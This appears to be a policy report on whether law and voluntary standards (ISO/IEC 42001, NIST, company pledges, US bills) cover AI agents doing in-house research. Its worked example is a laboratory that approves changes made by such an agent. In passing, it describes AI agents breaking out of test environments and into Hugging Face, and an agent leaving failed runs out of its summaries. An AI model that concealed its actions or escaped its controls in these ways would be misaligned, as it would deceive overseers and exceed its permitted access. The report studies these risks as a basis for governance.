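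A test of fitness for use works only if someone has stated the use, as with tool qualification in aviation. A laboratory that had written no requirement about medicine could pass the model trained without the medical threads. Effective challenge can work without a complete list of requirements because a good challenger can ask what is missing, but it depends on people who are able and willing to ask. JPMorgan's reviewers show that a firm can appoint such people and the question may still go unasked. For research, it seems best to combine independent tests for whatever the laboratory can specify with challengers for the rest.

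### The licence behind the inspector

Both regimes reach in-house systems because the state licenses the firm. A US national bank needs a charter from the OCC, and an EU medicine factory needs a manufacturing authorisation. In return, the firm accepts inspectors who can ask how it operates without first suspecting a breach. Authorities can restrict or withdraw the licence, which makes even non-binding guidance hard to ignore.

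AI developers face no equivalent oversight. New York and Illinois require statements from them rather than permits, and under the Illinois law a company hires its own auditor. The powers of the EU's AI Office come closest to a bank supervisor's, but lawyers dispute whether those powers cover an unsold model.

Staffing would limit any attempt to copy bank examinations. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026. Examining a single laboratory on the scale of a large bank, with 12 people for 12 weeks, would occupy almost a third of the team. In that time, the example laboratory's agent would propose another 4,800 changes.

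## Voluntary standards and commitments that cover internal use

Because AI developers need no licence to train a model, much of what governs their in-house use of AI is voluntary. A company can apply a voluntary standard to any part of its work, including research that no law clearly covers. The best-known standard also lets a company leave research out.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certifies

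ISO/IEC 42001, an international management system standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for how any particular model behaves. According to *Information technology*, a summary page from the retailer iTeh Standards, the organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, employ competent staff, monitor its operations, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them.

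A certificate therefore provides only indirect evidence about results. EY CertifyPoint (2023), which certified Google's energy management under a similar standard, warns on the certificate that it gives no assurance about the company's performance and that auditors examine only samples. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a newer standard meant to make auditors of AI management systems more competent and consistent.

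An organisation sets the scope of its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under clause 4.3, it has to consider the issues it faces, what customers, regulators and employees require, and how it depends on outside parties, according to *ISO 42001 Scope* by the compliance firm CertPro. CertPro accepts that a company may start with part of its business, but warns against choosing a scope mainly to save effort. The scope may include tools still in development or testing, according to *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba. The example laboratory could therefore include its research agent, but doesn't have to.

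Within that scope, the company chooses from a list of reference controls in Annex A and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability". Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, by a professional association for privacy specialists, describes several controls that matter for research:

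- The company must have objectives and processes for developing AI responsibly, and ways to verify and monitor its systems.
- It must identify the resources each system needs during its life, including data, tools, computing power and competent people.
- It must give staff a way to report concerns about AI.

No control in Annex A deals only with human oversight, but the guidance on responsible use suggests that people check a system's output and have the authority to override it. The laboratory's six engineers already have that authority.

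### The scope of developers' certificates

The certificates that AI developers publicise mostly list products. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and a separate certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. None of these lists includes an internal research tool.

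A product certificate doesn't cover how people use the product. Microsoft tells customers who want their own certificate that an assessor must still examine their controls and their set-up of Copilot. By the same logic, if a developer's researchers write training code with a model that the company also sells, the product's certificate doesn't show that anyone has examined their use of it.

IBM's certificate comes closer to research because it covers the management system for a family of models, Granite, rather than a finished application. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit covered governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards, took less than three months and found no failures to meet the standard. If the example laboratory chose a similar scope for its next model, the auditor could ask which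 tools the laboratory uses to build it. The laboratory's answer should include the agent, though listing the agent wouldn't show whether it works. Aviation regulators similarly reach tools through the product.

The scope of Anthropic's certificate is less clear. Anthropic (2025) announced it in January 2025 as a certificate for "our AI management system", without listing which systems that includes. A help page for customers lists the certificate among the credentials for the company's commercial products. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either. The certificate itself should state its scope, because auditors certify a management system for a stated scope. But none of these three pages supports a claim that the certificate covers Anthropic's research agents.

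OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists which of its products outside auditors have checked against which security and privacy frameworks. It doesn't include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though OpenAI names the standard as an influence on the document that explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies can't get a certificate for following it. The framework groups AI risk management into four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (understand the context and identify risks), Measure (test and track the risks) and Manage (decide what to do about them). Each function has numbered subcategories that describe results the organisation should achieve.

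Three subcategories relate to human oversight. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it. Map 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight, and Map 3.4 calls for it to do the same for operators' proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness.

Map 3.4 is the closest provision in either text to a duty to understand. If the laboratory followed it seriously, it would test whether the six engineers know where the agent tends to go wrong, for example that it may leave failed runs out of its summaries. This goes further than the EU's weakened rule on AI literacy. But an engineer could know the agent's general weaknesses and still not notice that this week's experiment had 19 failed variants.

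The NIST framework is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, so it applies to the agent whether or not the laboratory sells it. Because it is voluntary, NIST could write it this broadly without settling the arguments about "placing on the market" that make the EU's law uncertain.

NIST has compared its framework with ISO/IEC 42001 item by item. It maps Govern 3.2 to several ISO provisions, including those on responsible design and development and on objectives for responsible use. A company that already has an ISO management system can therefore use the same paperwork to claim that it meets much of the framework.

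In July 2024 NIST supplemented its AI Risk Management Framework with a profile for generative AI, which lists over-reliance on AI as a risk. A year later the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to revise the framework, but the changes it specified, such as removing references to misinformation and diversity, don't affect the subcategories on oversight.

### What the companies have promised

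In September 2026 OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which typically break a main claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

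A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished product because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Before its next run, the example laboratory would have to rely on other evidence, such as small test runs, its secure training environment and a review of what has changed. One of the smaller claims in the case might be that none of the quarter's 5,200 changes makes the next model more likely to conceal what it is doing. Someone would have to defend that claim, and a critic could ask how many variants the agent had tried and why the successful one had worked. A good safety case is therefore more likely than 5,200 separate approvals to expose a lack of understanding, although the laboratory could still have the agent write the case and an engineer sign it.

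In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI pledged to match it. An evaluator inside the example laboratory could choose an experiment, ask for every run and ask the engineer to explain the result. The value of this would depend on whether she could publish a finding the company disliked. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a reason for concern, but METR had begun that work before Anthropic made the commitment, so the redactions don't show how the company will carry it out.

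The broadest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
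2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's first layer applies "during training and deployment", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This covers the example laboratory's next model while the company trains it, but may not cover the agent that does the research if "deployment" means release to a third party, as it does in California and New York. A company that signed in good faith would probably include the agent, since agents broke out during tests at three of the signatories, an obvious reason for the promise about hacking. But the accord is about whether controls work, and a monitor can succeed in blocking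 dangerous actions even when no engineer can explain an experiment.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could commission very different audits and both claim to have kept their word. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could include a measure of how well staff understand AI-run research. The document also suggests that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to propose, by 28 November, a legal definition of "super intelligence" that later laws might use.

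### How a voluntary text can become binding

In the United States, voluntary standards can become binding mainly through the published frameworks that state laws require developers to follow. California requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. ISO/IEC 42001 is optional for the example laboratory, but if its framework said it would keep a certificate covering its research agent, dropping the agent from the certificate's scope could cost the laboratory up to $1 million in California.

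Companies can make weaker commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its approach as "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO 42001, a claim that an attorney general would struggle to disprove. For the risk that models circumvent oversight, the framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. This follows California's clause on the same risk but doesn't specify which internal models are covered.

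OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May and said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new document applies only the relevant parts of that approach. A company that divides its commitments this way can argue that state law enforces the legal document but not the more ambitious one. But if the company misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, the ban on false statements could apply to either document.

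Some laws name a standard. Colorado's 2024 text offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and also followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. This would have given companies a reason to follow the framework even though nobody could fine them for refusing.

The EU gives standards a more formal role. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the AI Act that it covers. European bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but adoption alone doesn't create this presumption. Even if the Commission listed it, the benefit for human oversight would be small, because ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI, while Article 14 concerns whether a system's design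 lets people understand and override it.

Harmonised standards could matter more for the most capable models. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show compliance only until a harmonised standard for the article's duties appears. That standard could require evidence that staff understand AI-run experiments, which the code doesn't. A developer that the Act doesn't cover, perhaps because its model stays in-house, wouldn't need the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standard.

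### Could the example laboratory get a certificate?

The laboratory could apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only its public chatbot. The auditor would then examine how the laboratory runs the chatbot and handles complaints. She may ask how the laboratory builds the underlying model, and the laboratory can answer by adding the agent to its list of tools. She would have no obvious reason to look at any of the 400 weekly changes, and the laboratory could still truthfully advertise the certificate.

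Now suppose the laboratory includes the agent. Its policy requires an engineer to approve each change before it goes into the training code. It defines a competent reviewer as someone with two years' experience writing software who has taken a half-day course on the agent. The software logs every approval. The auditor reads the policy, checks the course records and picks 20 of the past year's 20,800 changes.

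A sample of 20 changes would be a weak test even of the paperwork. If 1% of the changes (208) had no approval, the sample would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20). If every change has an approval, the laboratory gets its certificate even if none of the six engineers could explain a single experiment. It could pass the Illinois audit in the same way.

The result would be different if the laboratory had defined competence as the ability to say how many variants the agent had tried and what the next model might lose. The auditor could then ask the engineers those questions and record a failure if they couldn't answer. But the laboratory writes the definition, and it has the same reason to avoid a demanding one as to keep its published framework vague.

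A strict auditor can do more with the company's risk assessment. If the company lists careless approval as a risk, it has to decide how to treat that risk, and the auditor can ask for evidence that the treatment works, such as the results of planting known faults among the changes under review. If the company doesn't list the risk, the auditor can ask why, especially if an engineer has already used the channel for reporting concerns to warn that colleagues approve changes without reading them.

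## Proposals to extend oversight duties to internal research

Some members of Congress want the government to set more of the rules instead of letting companies define what makes a reviewer competent. Some researchers propose requiring companies to prove that their staff understand AI-run research. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026.

### The federal bills

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed it as pending in committee in September. Like the state laws, the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but several of its duties explicitly cover internal use. A company's published framework would have to explain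 how the company decides "whether to internally utilize" each frontier model. The bill omits California's word "extensively", so the example laboratory would have to review its agent's risks even if it planned to use the agent lightly.

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check, depending on the company's size over the previous three years:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois.
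- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending also needs a licensed verifier, which judges at least every six months whether the framework is good enough.

The verifier must examine risks from internal use as well as from release. But if the example laboratory earns $1 billion a year and spends $2 billion on AI, its three-year revenue is $3 billion, so it needs only the audit, which would check the laboratory against promises it wrote itself.

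The bill treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which California does not. A company would have found it harder to argue that the 2026 break-ins by AI agents fell outside this definition. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would automatically extend to later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. The example laboratory's next model is trained on documents the agent selected, using code the agent wrote, but not on the agent's outputs. An order against the agent would probably not cover that model unless the Secretary named it.

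The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban deployment by any developer that doesn't take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. It defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not cover an agent that a laboratory uses only internally. But the duty to take part begins when a company takes steps to start a training run, and the department could then demand code, training data and model weights. The bill also requires the department to analyse "automated AI development capabilities" for Congress.

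*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an author at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, calls the bill an exciting step. The Senate has not acted on the bill since sending it to committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would require companies to be able to shut their models down. It covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover an agent used only inside the laboratory. However, the Department of Homeland Security would have to update those definitions by rule every year and might later include in-house systems. The bill's reportable incidents include an AI concealing its actions from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism".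 The agent's 19 unreported test runs might count if the bill covered it and a regulator accepted the engineers' review as a monitoring mechanism.

The House bill of 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would choose which models to cover, so it would also decide whether the bill applied to in-house agents.

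Anthropic has written an AI safety bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models. The Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that automated research and development could amplify all three risks. But going by the Baker Botts summary, research automation would not by itself be grounds for stopping a model's release or use.

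A group of senators is working on another bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Semafor reported in September that the senators had not released the draft and that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a stricter bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

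### How the proposals compare

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's framework duty covered decisions about both internal and external deployment, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which they describe as AI helping to build new models "with little human involvement". Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

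The table also includes Hungary's idea of placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Covers internal use? | Names AI research automation? | Requires human understanding? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | In Senate committee | Partly: the information duty does, the release ban doesn't | Yes, as a subject for study | No | Government testing |
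| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act | Yes | No clear provision | No clear provision | Licensed verifiers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House | Commerce Department would decide | No clear provision | No clear provision | None described |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Not if the system stays in-house | No | No | Only after an emergency order |
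| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Yes | No | No | Yearly audit, plus a verifier for the largest |
| Trahan's revision | Outline only | Probably | Yes | None reported | Audits |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Apparently | Not as a ground for a halt | None reported | Registered evaluators |
| Hungary's idea | No bill | Yes, by its nature | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | EU teams |

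No federal text is known to require anyone to understand what the AI did. Trahan's revision comes closest to the subject, but much depends on how it defines "little human involvement". The example laboratory could argue that it has a great deal of human involvement because its six engineers approve every change. If lawmakers accepted that argument, 400 unread approvals a week would exempt the company from the rules on automated research. A definition based on who chose the experiments and wrote the conclusions would avoid this.

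Under the Hungarian idea, the EU would choose the teams, whereas it does not choose the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. EU governments can't normally propose legislation, so the European Commission would have to draft a law. Staffing would be difficult, since placing two people in each of ten laboratories would take more than half of the AI Office's present safety team. A team in the example laboratory's Dublin office would also see little if the company ran its agent only in San Francisco.

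### Which state laws would survive

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It explicitly includes developers that build models for their own internal use.

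A duty to understand AI-run research falls outside all three areas, so a state could argue that it was still free to require engineers to understand experiments. But the state could not require the company to report how well its engineers understood them, or to let an outsider check, so the duty would be very hard to enforce.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as a federal minimum that leaves more protective state laws in place. The full text isn't public.

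Industry groups want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure has little bearing on rules for a laboratory's own research.

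In June, 203 state legislators from both parties signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws in the earlier House draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as children's safety and fraud for the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI also opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless Congress first passes a sufficient federal law.

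All the bills now before Congress lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

### What researchers have proposed

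Most researchers' proposals concern how a company manages an internal system, such as who may use it and who checks it. Stix and colleagues would extend companies' safety policies to internal systems, set rules on who may use each system and for what, create an internal oversight board, and share selected information with governments. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts more emphasis on protecting internal models from theft and sabotage and on cooperation with the US government. At the example laboratory, these measures might stop an agent from leaking the company's code, but they would not show whether an engineer knew about the 19 failed runs.

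Kwon and Casper compare options instead of recommending one package. Each of their other remedies, like their limit on computing, has a drawback. Frequent reassessment keeps up with a changing system but takes staff away from other work. Giving regulators more information creates more places where secrets can leak.

Bodkin and colleagues would test comprehension directly, through audits in which the person who accepted a piece of AI-assisted work has to explain it. If a law required such audits and set a consequence for failing them, understanding the work would become a legal duty.

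### The case for extending the law

The argument for a legal duty to understand AI-run research needs four premises:

1. Automated research can cause serious harm, or build it into the next model, before any sale.
2. Companies will not control this well enough without a law.
3. People who understand the research catch problems that automated checks miss.
4. A law can produce that understanding, and not just paperwork, at an acceptable cost.

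OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, which is good evidence that AI can cause harm before it is sold. Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is a good reason to reserve emergency shutdowns for extreme cases, but a weaker reason against making companies keep records and explain experiments, which costs much less than a shutdown.

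Whether companies can manage alone is more disputed. OpenAI's voluntary pause suggests that they can, but companies are racing for speed, and Virkkunen complains that they lose track of their agents. Anthropic, which would have to obey a new law, argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that governments must do more.

The evidence is most mixed on whether human understanding helps. People miss many errors in code they didn't write, and the best automated reviewers now find most bugs in some tests. If the aim were to find bugs, a legislature might do better to require good automated checks. People are more useful for questions that nobody has written into the code, such as whether a result came from 20 attempts or whether the next model needs medical text. The premise therefore supports a duty covering experiments and conclusions, but gives little support to a duty to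 read every line of code.

Whether the law would produce more than paperwork depends on its wording, and so do most of the practical objections.

### A narrow duty for the example laboratory

A legislature could write the duty like this:

One proposal would require a large frontier developer, before starting a training run above 10^26 operations, to name an employee for each AI-run experiment that changed the run's data or methods. That employee would have to be able to explain, without help from an AI, everything the experiment tried (including what failed), why the company accepted the result, and what the new model might lose. Another named employee would have to be able to explain how the changes combine. The developer would have to keep complete records, and an independent examiner would have to question staff about a random sample of the experiments and tell the regulator what share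 they could explain.

An experiment would count as AI-run if an AI chose what to try or wrote the conclusion. The proposed duty would not at first set a minimum share of experiments that engineers must be able to explain, because nobody knows what share engineers at a real laboratory could explain.

Suppose that 130 of the 520 experiments the example laboratory runs in 13 weeks affect its next large training run. The engineer who approved the removal of the forum threads would have to look up the other 19 variants, which would give them a reason to repeat the successful one. The person responsible for the combined changes would have to compare the removal with the new filter on health articles. If a quarter of the 130 experiments had no adequate explanation, a sample of 17 would almost certainly include at least one unexplained experiment.

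#### Slower research

Kwon and Casper's worry about burdening ordinary experiments applies to safety research too. The draft excludes any experiment that doesn't feed into a large run. It would not have covered the work Anthropic's agents did on weak supervisors in April 2026 until the company used the results in a model.

If the engineers spent two hours preparing each explanation, the 130 experiments would take 260 hours, or about 8% of their time over the 13 weeks. That seems tolerable. But ten times as many experiments would take 83% of their time, and the laboratory would have to hire more people or use fewer of the agent's results. The duty therefore limits research to a speed that people can follow, and its supporters would have to defend this openly. Companies racing each other will object most to this limit.

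#### Measuring understanding

Some of the engineers' answers would be easy to check, because the records would show how many variants the agent tried. But two examiners could disagree about whether an engineer has given a sensible account of what the model might lose. They could score some of the same interviews separately, so that the regulator could see how often they disagreed.

An engineer could also memorise a briefing that the agent wrote. If the briefing was complete, she would at least know about the failed runs. The examiner could ask a follow-up question that the briefing didn't cover.

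#### Leaking secrets

Anthropic raised this objection when it redacted METR's assessment. Under the draft duty, the examiner could work on the company's premises and report only what share of the experiments staff could explain. The FRONTIER Act offers a useful rule for the remaining disputes. It would let a company impose only "narrowly tailored" security measures on a verifier, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The law would also need a waiting period before an examiner could join a competitor, because she would take her knowledge with her.

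#### Too few regulators

Seventeen two-hour interviews take 34 hours. If ten laboratories each started four large runs a year, the interviews for all of them would take 1,360 hours, which is less than one person's working year. Checking the answers against the records could take several times longer. This is far less time than it would take to examine each laboratory the way regulators examine banks.

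Private examiners would reduce the burden on the state, but the government would first have to license them. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write licensing rules. The duty would apply to the largest developers one year after the department licensed the first verifier with capacity to take them on. If the department took the full 180 days, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if no suitable verifier applied. In 18 months, the example laboratory's agent would propose about 31,200 changes.

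#### Moving abroad

Schruers warns that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Laboratories can move research more easily than customers, and China exempts in-house development from its main rules on generative AI. In response, a country could also require the records and the examiner's report before anyone sold the finished model there, as aviation regulators require evidence about software tools before they approve an aircraft. A laboratory that trained in Beijing and sold in California would then gain little from the move. The requirement would not cover a laboratory that never sold anything in the United States, or the agents it used.

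The draft applies only when a large training run is about to start, so it also does not cover harm during the research itself and would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act's rules on incident reports and emergency orders suit that danger better.
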